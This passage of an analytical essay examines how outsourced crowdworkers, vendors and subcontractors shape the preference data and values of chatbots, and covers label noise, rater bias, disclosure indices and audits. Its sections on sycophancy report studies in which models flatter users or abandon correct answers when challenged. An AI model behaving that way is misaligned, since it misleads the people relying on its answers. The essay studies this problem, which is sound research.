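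Workers also risked little by using AI. Researchers approved payment for 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions, including all 60 with a recorded payment decision where the instructions clearly banned AI. In the earlier calculation about cutting corners, the chance of getting caught was close to zero. Better pay doesn't seem to solve this, since assistance was more common in submissions with higher rewards, perhaps because those tasks were harder.

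Buyers don't always notice chatbot answers, or act when they do. Of 100 researchers who had paid crowdworkers to write text, 44 had seen such answers, according to *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026). About one in seven of those 44 had kept them in their data without treating them differently. Programs that complete tasks without a human are a smaller problem for now. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that found very few signs of them on most platforms. Mechanical Turk was the exception, at 16%, probably because of old-fashioned scripts.

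### What careless labels do to a reward model

Suppose that 80% of careful raters would prefer answer A to answer B, but one label in five gets flipped because somebody rushed or clicked the wrong button. A wins when a rater prefers it and the label survives (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64), or when a rater prefers B and the label flips (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). The data will therefore show A winning 68% of the time. More generally, if p is the true share and e is the share of flipped labels:

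observed share = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the two answers' scores is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that A is preferred to B. At 80% the gap is 1.39, and at 68% it is 0.75. The reward model still ranks A above B, but the gap is only about half as large. The ranking stays the same as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped.

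That is a high tolerance for error. A random guess between two labels is wrong half the time, so flipping one label in five is equivalent to 40% of workers guessing. An error rate of 20% is also realistic. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) reports that when people had to work out whether "they" referred to one person or several, local students got about 19% of the answers wrong, and crowdworkers who called themselves experts in English got about 31% wrong.

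The damage varies with how clear the preference was to begin with.

| Careful raters who prefer A | Share after 20% of labels flip | Score gap without errors | Score gap with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 53% | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 80% | 68% | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| 99% | 79% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

In the last row, which is the most worrying, random errors make an answer that 99% of careful people would reject look like one that only about 80% would reject. A recipe for poison could then receive roughly the penalty that a slightly clumsy paragraph deserves. Errors also mean that close calls need many more labels. Showing a 55% preference with a margin of two standard errors takes about 400 labels without errors and about 1,100 with them.

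A smaller gap matters because training usually balances the reward against a penalty for drift. If errors were equally common everywhere, the developer could compensate by reducing the penalty. But if the French labels came through a careless subcontractor and the English ones didn't, training would push the model less firmly towards good behaviour in French.

A developer that knows the error rate can recover the original figure: (0.68 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.8. To find the rate, it needs a sample of items with answers it trusts. All of this applies only to random errors, because averaging does not reduce a bias that many labellers share.

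### What repeated labels repair

The usual remedy is to have several people label the same item and take the majority answer. For a question with a right answer and a 20% error rate, a majority of three is wrong when at least two of the three are wrong:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

Collecting three labels per item roughly halves the error, to 10.4%, and collecting five reduces it to 5.8%, but they cost three and five times as much. At $1 a label, $30,000 would buy one label each for 30,000 items or three labels each for 10,000. The larger set may well be better for training a reward model, since the model averages over similar prompts. More accurate labels are probably worth the money for a test that decides whether a model is safe to release.

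Majority voting is less suitable for matters of taste. If each rater has a 68% chance of choosing A, a majority of 25 raters will choose A more than 95% of the time, and a developer that keeps only the winner will conclude that hardly anyone prefers B. Keeping the individual votes avoids this error at no extra labelling cost.

Extra labels help only if people make their mistakes independently. Three people who read the same bad translation will make the same mistake, as they did with the Brussels tenant. Three accounts run by one person, or three workers who consult the same chatbot, will also agree more than they should. In these cases the agreement score rises without the data improving.

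### When intermediaries improve the data

The drone survey is also evidence in favour of intermediaries, or at least of good ones. Xu and Malkin asked the same questions on Mechanical Turk and Prolific, paid $15 an hour on both, and required everyone to live in the United States and have an approval rate above 98%. Both surveys had one platform between the researchers and the workers, yet suspected chatbot use was ten times higher on Mechanical Turk. The way Prolific recruits and vets workers, and its reputation among them, apparently matter a great deal.

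An intermediary can also see patterns that its clients can't. A platform with someone's last thousand answers can spot a habit that a lab would struggle to see in five. In the Prolific study, leaving out the 21 heaviest users of ChatGPT would have cut assisted submissions from 1% to 0.4%. Sehgal and colleagues recommend vetting workers across studies for this reason, though the high approval rate suggests there is room for improvement.

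A managed group can cost less than crowdworkers even when its nominal price is higher. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, crowdworkers nominally cost $41 per 100 examples, but the researchers had to exclude 23 of the 41 workers, which raised the real cost to $93. The managed group, made up of students, cost $69. The students were also more accurate, although the group was too small to rule out chance. Expert recruitment may offer similar savings on harder work. *ProfBench*, for example, used a vendor to find experts.

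Vendors also commonly hide test questions with known answers in the normal work and remove people who get too many wrong. If workers must get at least nine out of ten two-option questions right, someone who guesses has about a 1% chance of passing. But an honest worker who gets 80% of such questions right would pass only 38% of the time, so the test would throw out most of the good workers too. With easier questions, which an honest worker gets right 98% of the time, the pass rate rises to 98%.

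The test questions used to check annotators tend to be easy. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), for instance, took its test questions from examples on which annotators already agreed very strongly. Such questions catch people who aren't reading, but they are little help in identifying who can handle a difficult case.

Review by a second person can help with difficult cases. One of the Indian offices checked every task in a project for cashierless shops at its own expense, and a manager put the quality at 99.5%. The client hadn't asked for these checks, but the office hoped good results would persuade the client to pay for dedicated reviewers. The figure comes from the office's own audit, but the checks are still an example of a vendor caring more about quality than its client did.

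Reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose 200 of 1,000 labels are wrong. If a reviewer corrects 140 of them but also overturns 40 of the 800 right ones, 100 wrong labels remain. This halves the error rate but requires reading every label twice. A less knowledgeable reviewer could easily make the labels worse, as the business expert on Outlier complained.

A vendor can add layers of review without involving more companies, since it can put annotators and reviewers in the same room. But when a second vendor's work goes through the main vendor's reviewers, the longer chain may well produce better labels than a single vendor that doesn't check its work.

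### Has anyone isolated the number of tiers?

None of these studies separates the effect of the number of tiers from the effects of pay, skill and type of task. The study of Indian offices had no comparison group, and the American survey asked people about their working conditions but did not test their labels. The drone survey kept pay and task the same, but both platforms it compared were at tier one.

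A lab could run the missing experiment without much trouble. It would take one guideline and a few thousand comparisons, and mix in items whose answers a panel of experts had already agreed on. It would then randomly assign each batch to either the main vendor's own workers or a subcontractor's. Both groups would come from the same countries, pass the same qualifying test, and have the same pay and time per task. The lab would compare their accuracy on the items the experts had answered, and record which version of the guideline each worker saw and how many questions came back from each group.

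If direct workers got 90% of the settled items right and subcontracted workers 87%, the lab would need about 1,800 answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In practice it would need more, because each person tends to repeat the same kinds of errors.

If an extra company does harm mainly by keeping part of the money, an experiment that holds workers' pay equal won't capture most of that harm. The lab would therefore need another group in which the second vendor received a normal fee and set pay and deadlines itself. The difference between the two subcontracted groups would show how much of the damage came from pay and deadlines, and the rest could be attributed to passing the work along.

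An older experiment could be adapted to study the guidelines separately. As Veselovsky and colleagues describe it, some crowdworkers shortened medical abstracts in several steps, each working from the previous person's summary, while others shortened the original directly. Doing the same with a labelling guideline would separate the effect of shortening the text from the effect of having several people rewrite it in turn.

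Google and GlobalLogic may already have data for a rougher comparison. GlobalLogic employed some raters directly and hired others through at least seven staffing firms. If both groups answered the same test questions, an analyst could compare their scores in an afternoon, but would still need to account for the difference in pay.

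## How much do outsourced workers shape a frontier model's values?

Hidden test questions can check a rater only when somebody already knows the right answer. Many of the labels that shape a model's values have no established right answer. For example, careful raters could disagree about how bluntly an assistant should tell a new restaurant owner that a business plan won't work.

How much influence raters have depends on what the lab changes for comparison. It could replace all its raters and keep the guideline, keep the raters and change the guideline, or stop using human labels altogether, and the model might change a little in one case and a lot in another. No frontier lab appears to have published such an experiment, so the evidence comes mostly from public datasets, small open models and fieldwork.

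### From a published value to an answer

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents about how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) covers, among other things, how a model should prioritise conflicting instructions. OpenAI calls it a "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which lists several Claude models among its authors.

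Suppose a lab's document says the assistant should be honest, and the lab wants it to correct users who are wrong even when they would rather hear agreement. For this invented example, the table traces that value from the document to the restaurant owner, whose plan assumes a full house every Monday.

| Step | In this case | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Published statement | The assistant should be honest | The company's own authors |
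| Labelling guideline | Prefer the answer that points out serious mistakes | The lab's staff, and any vendor that shortens or translates the text |
| Preference label | One answer opens with the problem, the other praises the menu first | The rater, unless a reviewer overrules the choice |
| Reward model | Thousands of such choices become scores | The lab's engineers, who select the labels and decide how to combine them |
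| Released model | The assistant answers a real restaurant owner | The lab, which sets how hard to train, tests the result and releases it |

The rater controls only one of the five steps, but that step requires interpreting a general guideline in a particular case. Both answers mention the mistake, and the guideline doesn't cover whether praise may come first. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that every preference label involves such interpretation, whether by a person or an AI model, because principles such as "avoid harm" and "respect free speech" don't specify how to trade one off against the other.

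*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) proposes a way to measure how annotators use their discretion, with test principles such as "The AI should be as helpful to the user as possible." *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* reports that such measurements show that the priority of one principle over another can differ between datasets and between annotators. If annotators keep choosing the more helpful answer over the more cautious one, they teach the model to put helpfulness first, even if no document states that priority.

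The lab can check how the trained model behaves. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests that measure how well models follow OpenAI's Model Spec. A good test of honesty might catch a model that uses praise to obscure bad news, but tests like these could easily miss a habit that no written principle mentions.

### Do raters reward flattery?

The best-known argument that raters influence models concerns sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them even when the facts don't support it. People like answers that agree with them, so a reward model trained on their choices will score agreement highly.

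In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) at Meta looked for this preference in three public datasets. They used an AI grader to score how strongly each answer agreed with the user, then compared the answers people preferred with the ones they rejected. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more, minus the share in which it agreed less.

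| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred answer agreed more | Preferred answer agreed less | Gap (points) | Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, choosing as if they had written the request | 35.5% | 24.9% | 10.6 | 3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open website | 28.4% | 19.8% | 8.6 | 23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 | −2.3 |

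Part of the overall gap is harmless, because a good assistant agrees with users who are right. The last column is a better test, and there the crowdworkers rewarded agreement much less than the website's users, who were choosing for themselves. When the stakes rose from low to high, the crowdworkers' overall gap fell from 12.5 points to 2.9, while the website users' gap rose from 7.8 to 16.3. The datasets differ in their prompts and models as well as their people, so this comparison can't prove that paid raters are harder to flatter. But it doesn't support the idea that outsourcing makes models sycophantic.

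The crowdworkers still had a tilt. Leaving out ties, they preferred the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models, from the base model that comes out of pre-training to the finished assistant. They inserted a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question and measured how far it moved the model towards B. Every base model shifted towards the suggested answer before any rater had taught it to, and it shifted more for a professor's opinion than for an unreliable person's.

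The second test gave a different result. After the model answered, the researchers objected: "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models largely kept their answers, while every version with further training dropped correct answers more often than its base. So this form of sycophancy does arise in the later stages, where human judgement usually enters. Raters may not have caused it, because those stages also include imitation of written answers and, in some of these models, preferences from another AI. The models were also small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

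### Why chatbots write "nuanced"

Word choice matters little compared with honesty, but it's a good place to look for workers' influence because presumably no lab asked its model to favor particular words. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave two versions of Meta's Llama the first halves of nearly 10,000 medical abstracts and had them write the rest. One was the base model, and the other had received further training, including on preferences. The version with further training used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, against 0.6 for the base model, and the verb "underscore" 124.9 times, against 4.3.

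The researchers then tested whether people like such words. They recruited 400 participants from Global South countries where English is widely used, 90% of them in Africa, to resemble the workforce that AI companies often hire. The participants compared pairs of abstracts of similar length and content, one with many of the suspect words and one with few. They preferred the version with more of them 52.4% of the time. The preference is tiny, but with 4,039 usable ratings it is unlikely to be due to chance.

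This is the clearest evidence of an accidental imprint, though it has gaps. Llama's later training changed more than preferences, and abstracts full of these words may also differ in other ways that readers like. The result reversed for pairs that included the word "nuanced", with participants choosing the abstract with more of these words only 46.6% of the time. Juzek and Ward suspect that "nuanced" had become too conspicuous. An earlier study, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), suggested that raters treat "delve" differently from other words that models favour.

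The experiment also had no comparison group from richer countries, so it can't show that the participants' location mattered. Perhaps they used certain words as a shortcut when skimming an unfamiliar text, as hurried people anywhere might. The researchers excluded almost half the participants, many for missing an instruction hidden in the text. If skimming is the explanation, a vendor's time limits could affect a model's style more than its choice of country does.

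### Does it matter who the raters are?

Raters' backgrounds affect some labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) cites research showing that annotators' beliefs and identities influence which messages they call toxic. It also cites a study in which language datasets and models agreed disproportionately with Western, white, college-educated and younger people. That result doesn't fit the simple claim that workers in poorer countries pass their own outlook on to models.

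Individual tastes may matter less than group tastes. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) built a reward model with one part for the preferences all raters share and another for how each person departs from them. They fitted it to Community Alignment and to PRISM, a dataset with participants from 75 countries. The personal part did not reliably improve predictions of people's later choices.

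The method found strong personal preferences that the researchers had planted in artificial data, so the failure probably wasn't a simple malfunction. It could still have missed weak preferences or ones that the model represents differently. If the result holds, replacing one rater would change little. Replacing the whole group might change more, but this study didn't test that.

### Why more labels do not remove a shared tilt

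Random slips mostly cancel out in the average, but a habit that raters share does not. Suppose two answers are equally good, so that unbiased raters would split evenly, and all the raters have a slight weakness for the warmer one. If that adds 0.4 to the log-odds of choosing it, the share becomes

1 / (1 + e^−0.4) = 0.60

A lab that buys 100 independent labels will typically get a result within about five points of 60%. Buying 10,000 narrows that to about half a point, which only makes the lab more certain of the wrong number. A tilt of 0.4 is realistic, since the crowdworkers' 59% preference for agreeable answers corresponds to about 0.35.

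In the Bradley–Terry model, the warm answer now scores 0.4 points higher than it should. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains formally how training can enlarge such an advantage. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of the warm answer over the other by e^(d/λ), where d is the undeserved difference in score and λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The table shows how often a model would give the favoured answer if it started out equally likely to give either.

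| Penalty strength λ | Tilt of 0.1 | Tilt of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 62% | 88% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 98% |

The participants slightly preferred words like "underscore", by about 0.1. With a weak penalty, even that small preference could become an obvious mannerism. Real training is messier because a model chooses among a vast number of answers and rarely reaches the ideal.

Raters who resemble each other also give the lab less information than their number suggests. If any two labels have a correlation of ρ, then n labels are worth roughly

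n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 1,000 labels and a correlation of 0.05, that is 1,000 / 50.95, or about 20. Buying 10,000 labels would still give the equivalent of about 20. Correlation doesn't create the tilt, but it makes the average less reliable and can mislead a lab that counts every label as a fresh opinion.

This figure depends on how the workers are grouped. If the 1,000 labels came from ten unrelated groups of 100, with the same correlation inside each group, they would be equivalent to about 168 independent labels. Using several vendors could therefore help if their workers form unrelated groups, though a shared guideline or subcontractor would undo some of the benefit. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply the same formula to 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1, and get about 48. They note that nobody has directly measured the correlation among the raters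 who train chatbots.

### Could strained raters change a model's tone?

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters under prolonged stress may start to prefer answers that comfort the user at once and put off practical advice. They call this rater state bias because it would come from the rater's condition at the time, not from a lasting trait. Colleagues who work the same shifts and see the same disturbing material could all develop the same bias, so their agreement scores would look fine.

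In one illustration, a fifth of the labels come from strained raters, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. This shifts an even split to 53% in favour of that answer and raises its score by about 0.12. These numbers are assumptions. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, with little from people who compare chatbot answers. Sama's history makes it plausible that the same person might do both kinds of work, but public sources seldom show who moved between them.

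The paper therefore offers a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but does not report that stress has changed any model. The test would use 200 prompts in four equal groups: trauma and grief, loneliness, neutral questions, and borderline safety cases such as hints of self-harm. Software would measure how early each answer offers comfort, how much comfort it gives compared with advice, and how often the model refuses to engage. If the hypothesis is right, the comforting style should be strongest when the user is distressed and nearly absent when the question is neutral.

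A company could produce the same pattern by deliberately designing a warm assistant, so the audit alone can't identify the cause. A proposed pilot on three versions of the open model Tülu 3 would test only whether the measurements work. A direct test would need records that vendors and labs hold. It would compare the same rater's choices before and after long exposure to disturbing material, and check that the tasks hadn't changed. If the choices stayed stable, the hypothesis would be much less plausible.

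### When the client decides what things mean

Raters can also share a bias because they all follow the same instructions. In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) make a strong case that people worry too much about workers' personal biases and too little about clients' biases. They spent several weeks in 2019 at two image-labelling companies, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia, and conducted 24 interviews with annotators, managers and engineers.

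A client asked a company in Sofia to label photographs of faces and emailed it a list of seven ethnic categories: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and "Afroamerican". The company's annotators were refugees and migrants from the Middle East, and the list had no separate category for people from that region. Yet Ali, who managed the project, said nobody had asked him about it. When a researcher asked how anyone could tell whether a person was over 65, he said "Everything is clear!" as he zoomed in on the skin around the eyes.

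By contrast, a prospective client once gave the Buenos Aires team footage of a petrol station and let the annotators invent the categories for the vehicles. They had to decide whether an SUV was a car and whether ambulances needed their own category. The freedom made them uneasy, and they tried to work out what the client would value most. Elisabeth, a reviewer, recalled an earlier project in which she had been sure of her interpretation until the client rejected it, and she concluded that she had been wrong.

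Questions at this company went from annotator to reviewer, then to the team leader, the quality department and finally the client. People at both companies defined quality in much the same way, as doing what the client expects. On this account, changing the categories would affect the data far more than replacing the annotators would.

Findings from image labelling at two small companies apply only partly to chatbots. Choosing between two pieces of advice leaves more room for personal judgement than counting lorries, and raters often have no one to ask for guidance. But the incentives are similar wherever a rater's score depends on agreement with a reviewer. The three preference datasets also fit this view to some extent. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the datasets differ partly because each project asked people to judge different things, and the client chooses what to ask.

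Clients can impose only the preferences they have thought of. A client can instruct raters to prefer honest answers, but that won't stop them from liking the word "underscore" if nobody at the lab has noticed that they do. Clients therefore probably have most of the influence over a model's deliberate values, while raters have more influence over its unplanned habits.

### Principles, synthetic data and the base model

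Both arguments assume that models still learn a lot from human labels. A developer can instead have an AI model choose between answers using a list of written principles, a method known as AI feedback. For Tülu 3, OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for newly generated comparisons and some of the answers that Tülu 3 learned to imitate. The people who write the principles or the judging model's instructions then influence the trained model more directly than any human rater does.

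Developers can also teach values through model-written text. A 2026 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes experiments in which researchers trained a base model on fictional stories, documents about who Claude is, and imitations of ordinary training text. The base model also already has some habits, such as the deference to professors that Yao and colleagues found before any preference training.

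A model's behaviour can change even after training, without any rater or vendor being involved. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models.

Raters probably matter less than they did when they supplied nearly all the preferences, but AI feedback doesn't necessarily remove their influence. If human raters trained GPT-4o to prefer a certain tone, GPT-4o's feedback could pass that preference on to Tülu 3, whose developers never met those raters. The raters' influence would be harder to trace because Tülu 3's records would list only an AI judge.

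Written principles can also cause sycophancy without any human rater. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 attractive values, including empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour agreement. A small Llama model trained with judges that emphasised these values showed about 3 points more inappropriate agreement than versions whose judges played them down. Randomly chosen values raised it in some cases and lowered it in others, so the result shows that a badly worded rubric can cause sycophancy, but not that this usually happens.

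Some expert judgement may be hard to write down. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to produce legal work at three intended levels of quality for 30 tasks, then asked practising lawyers to assess it. The lawyers' judgements matched the intended order 67% of the time when they compared two documents, but only 54% when they scored documents with expert-written rubrics, which also took more than twice as long. AI judges showed the same pattern, so the advantage of comparison was not specific to humans. One of the researchers works for Snorkel AI, which sells training data, and the quality levels were artificial. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a list of principles can replace everything an experienced person notices.

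### What developers disclose about the human share

Recent documents confirm that people still do this work, but give no figure for how much it matters. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5 system card*, from July 2026, says that workers from data work platforms help through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". It doesn't say how many workers took part, or how many of the preferences came from people and how many from AI models.

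Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the same model lists preference data, private datasets from third parties, AI-generated text, user feedback and data from employees' use of internal models. It reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, without separating what people wrote from what machines generated, and names no data vendor. OpenAI likewise lists human trainers among its sources.

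The percentage of training tokens that outsourced workers produce would be a poor measure of their influence, because human judgement enters mostly in the later stages of training, where a small amount of data has a large effect. A lab would learn more by training two copies of a model, one on human preferences and one on AI preferences based on the same principles, and comparing how they behave. Outsiders can't make that comparison from public documents.

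### What the extra companies change

Layers of review can reduce workers' influence on a model. At the companies in Buenos Aires and Sofia, supervisors corrected anyone who departed from the client's view, so the finished work mostly reflected that view. If that is typical, outsourcing hides who chose the values more than it changes them. Miceli and colleagues, who write that "accountability is diluted", observed that some vendors also passed parts of large projects to other firms, and that nobody recorded who had made which decision about the data.

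Intermediaries can also change a model's values through decisions that look purely practical. The founder of the Sofia company explained one project in English, and Ali translated her briefing into Arabic for annotators who needed it. An intern there said that ideas about race and gender were hard to explain across languages. When a vendor shortens or translates a guideline, as the vendors did for the Brussels tenant, it is writing part of that guideline. Its choice of recruits also influences which habits the raters share, and its time limits influence whether they read to the end.

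There is better evidence that subcontracting hides where a model's values come from than that it changes those values. Nobody seems to have given the same guidelines to direct and subcontracted raters and compared the values of the resulting models. But a lab that can't trace the work beyond its main vendor will struggle to tell whether an unwanted behavior came from its own instructions, a translation of them or the raters themselves.

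A lab with several vendors can narrow down the cause fairly cheaply by sending all of them the same guideline and a few hundred identical comparisons. If one vendor's raters consistently prefer the comforting answer and another's don't, the lab's original guideline can't be the whole explanation.

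## Can an outsider audit how a model's values were shaped?

A lab writes the guidelines, pays for the labels and trains the model, so it can send identical comparisons to all its vendors. Regulators, journalists and academics lack that control and can only query the finished model, read what its developer publishes and, with luck, find a worker who is willing to talk.

### The record behind one label

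In this invented case, the Brussels tenant got bad advice partly because of a label that a cousin in Antananarivo produced. An auditor would need six kinds of record to explain that label, and several companies hold them.

| Record | What the auditor could learn from it | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline version | Whether the rater saw the rule that the lab wrote | The lab has the original, the main vendor its one-page version, and the second vendor the translation |
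| Worker group | Which language and country the raters had in common | The second vendor, which recruited the contractor |
| Companies involved | Where instructions or money could have gone missing | Each company knows only the ones it deals with |
| Pay and time limit | Whether the rater could afford to read carefully | The main vendor set the time limit, and the second vendor paid the contractor |
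| Review history | Whether anyone questioned or changed the answer | The second vendor, which reported only full agreement |
| Use in training | Which reward model learned from the label, and how much weight it had | The lab |

The lab has the original guideline and the training record, but little record of the steps between them. An auditor would also have to match records across companies, starting from an account number that only the main vendor can trace.

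An auditor who compared all three versions of the guideline would soon notice that "asks where the tenant lives" had become "takes the tenant's country into account". If the auditor had only the lab's original, a label that followed the later wording would look like a careless rater's mistake.

These records would show how people made the labels, but not how much the labels changed the model. To measure that, the lab would have to retrain its reward model without the second vendor's labels. If answers that merely mention a country then lost most of their scoring advantage, the auditor could attribute that advantage to those labels. Outsiders can't run this test on a closed model, however many documents they collect.

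### What companies publish

The best public comparison of what developers disclose is an annual index led by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators for one flagship model each. The mean score was just under 41. The researchers had contacted 23 companies. One replied that its team was too busy, and several of those that declined, including Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia, received no score.

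Three of the indicators concern paid human work. A company earns a point each for naming its five largest sources of new human-made data, publishing the instructions it gives those sources, and disclosing the workers' pay, location and protections. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* illustrates the detail required with an invented answer, in which a vendor pays workers in Kenya 15,000 shillings a month and protects them from toxic material in specified ways.

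The table compares these points with those for publishing how the model should behave. Where the table gives a range, the company's total for data acquisition is consistent with any score in that range.

| Company | Human data work (of 3) | All data acquisition (of 12) | Behaviour policy (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 3 | 12 | 4 |
| AI21 Labs | 2–3 | 11 | 4 |
| Writer | 0–3 | 7 | 2 |
| Google | 0 | 4 | 3 |
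| Meta | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Anthropic | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Amazon | 0–2 | 2 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | 0–2 | 2 | 3 |
| Alibaba | 0–2 | 2 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Midjourney | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At least seven of the 13 companies scored zero on human data work, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Most of the same companies scored well on behaviour policy. Anthropic got full marks there, so the public can read in detail how Claude should behave, but they can't find out which vendors' workers helped to train it.

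Of those four, Anthropic came closest to earning a point for labour practices. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic's contract requires crowd work vendors to meet minimum standards for workers' wellbeing and to "consider implementing" its best practices. Anthropic did not get the point because it did not disclose pay. Google described a general policy, which includes paying above the local living wage, but did not describe the labour practices for the model under review.

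IBM's full marks show that a company can disclose all this and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which want to know what went into a model because they take on some of its risks when they build on it. IBM also put the total cost of one model in the scored family at about $10 million. A frontier lab has more to lose if a competitor copies its methods.

Even a perfect score on these indicators would leave large gaps in an audit. If a vendor manages the workers, the lab only has to publish the instructions it gave the vendor. In the tenant case, the lab could earn the point by publishing its careful original guideline, even though the cousin worked from a single sentence. A company can also earn the point for labour practices by admitting that it doesn't know what they are, which at least rewards honesty. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta did not earn that point either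 by disclosing their practices or by admitting they didn't know them.

The mean score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41, but this is weak evidence of how much companies' behaviour changed, because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. Another 55 were new and 36 were reworked, and Wan and colleagues also made several indicators stricter. Companies did become less open in some ways. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped publishing the computing power and energy it used, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of contacted companies agreeing to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. The secrecy about data labour predates the new indicators. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani et al., 2025) had already named it as an area of persistent opacity.

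In July 2026, Stanford's site still presented the December 2025 edition as current. The models in that edition, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, are now old, but Anthropic's July 2026 documents for Claude Opus 5 don't name any data vendor either.

Outsiders can learn much more about the AI models that influenced a new model than about the workers who did. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) traced the ancestry of 15 model families by hand and recorded 2,778 links, some of them nine steps back. Its 13 types of link include one model rating another's answers, but all of them connect models and data, and none represents human labour. Such a map could show that GPT-4o supplied preferences for Tülu 3, but not who had rated GPT-4o's own answers.

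### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template from the EU's AI Office. The duty took effect in August 2025, and penalties are due to start a year later. California's training-data law, AB 2013, requires a high-level summary of the datasets used to develop a generative AI system.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists the kinds of information a developer could disclose and notes which laws require each. AB 2013, for example, covers data sources, licensing and the use of synthetic data, and both laws cover personal information. The paper also lists vendors, their contracts, and who labelled the data and for what pay, but it cites no law requiring any of these. A developer can therefore probably comply with both laws without naming its vendors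 or disclosing what labellers were paid. The list is not a full legal analysis, though. Both laws require some information about how and from whom a developer collected its data, and a determined regulator might stretch that requirement to cover vendors.

Developers' statements so far suggest that none has extended the EU's template for training-data summaries to cover the people who label and rate data. Meta says on its website that any labels in its data "might show things like sentiment, topic, safety, relevance, image captions or human ratings". In its EU summary for the model Muse Spark, Meta (2026) says that AI models generated "ideal responses" for training, and answers "No" when asked about sources outside the template's main categories. People may still have rated Muse Spark's answers, because their work could fall under one of the main categories. The template requires more detail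 about web crawling. Google (2026) had to state its crawlers' names, purposes and behaviour, and the period in which they collected data.

Shen and colleagues argue that such laws rest on three fallacies. One is the specification gap, a mismatch between a law's purpose and the information it requires. If the purpose is to find out why a model flatters people, the number of tokens in its training data won't help, but the guideline might.

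The enforcement gap is that there is no way to check what companies report. Questioning a model cannot reveal whether its developer told the truth about raters' pay. Shen and colleagues expect that challenges may have to come from people who know a statement is false, such as data workers and vendors. But these people sign confidentiality agreements.

The final problem is the impact gap, which means that even accurate information may change nothing. Most people don't read mandatory disclosures or find them useful. Two of the researchers, Klyman and Bommasani, also work on the Stanford index, and the paper criticizes the index on the same grounds because it is unclear what each data indicator should achieve.

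This last objection is weaker for data work than for consumer labels, because a disclosure about vendors can be useful with only a few readers. A union that learns which lab its members work for can use the information at once, even if no user of the chatbot sees it.

### Testing the finished model

Outsiders can also compare a model's behaviour with its developer's published policy, without access to workers or contracts. Most of the companies in the index publish enough of their policy for this. If a model breaks a rule in 2% of relevant conversations, a test of 150 independent relevant conversations has a 95% chance of catching at least one violation (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95).

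An outside tester can find a fault in an assistant's answers more easily than its cause. Suppose a tester asks 300 questions about tenancy in French and 300 in English, and the assistant applies the wrong country's law in 12% of the French answers and 4% of the English ones. The eight-point gap is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The cause could be a mistranslated guideline, but it could equally well be a careless French vendor or a base model trained on too little Belgian law. Asking the assistant more questions would measure the gap more precisely but would not show which explanation is right.

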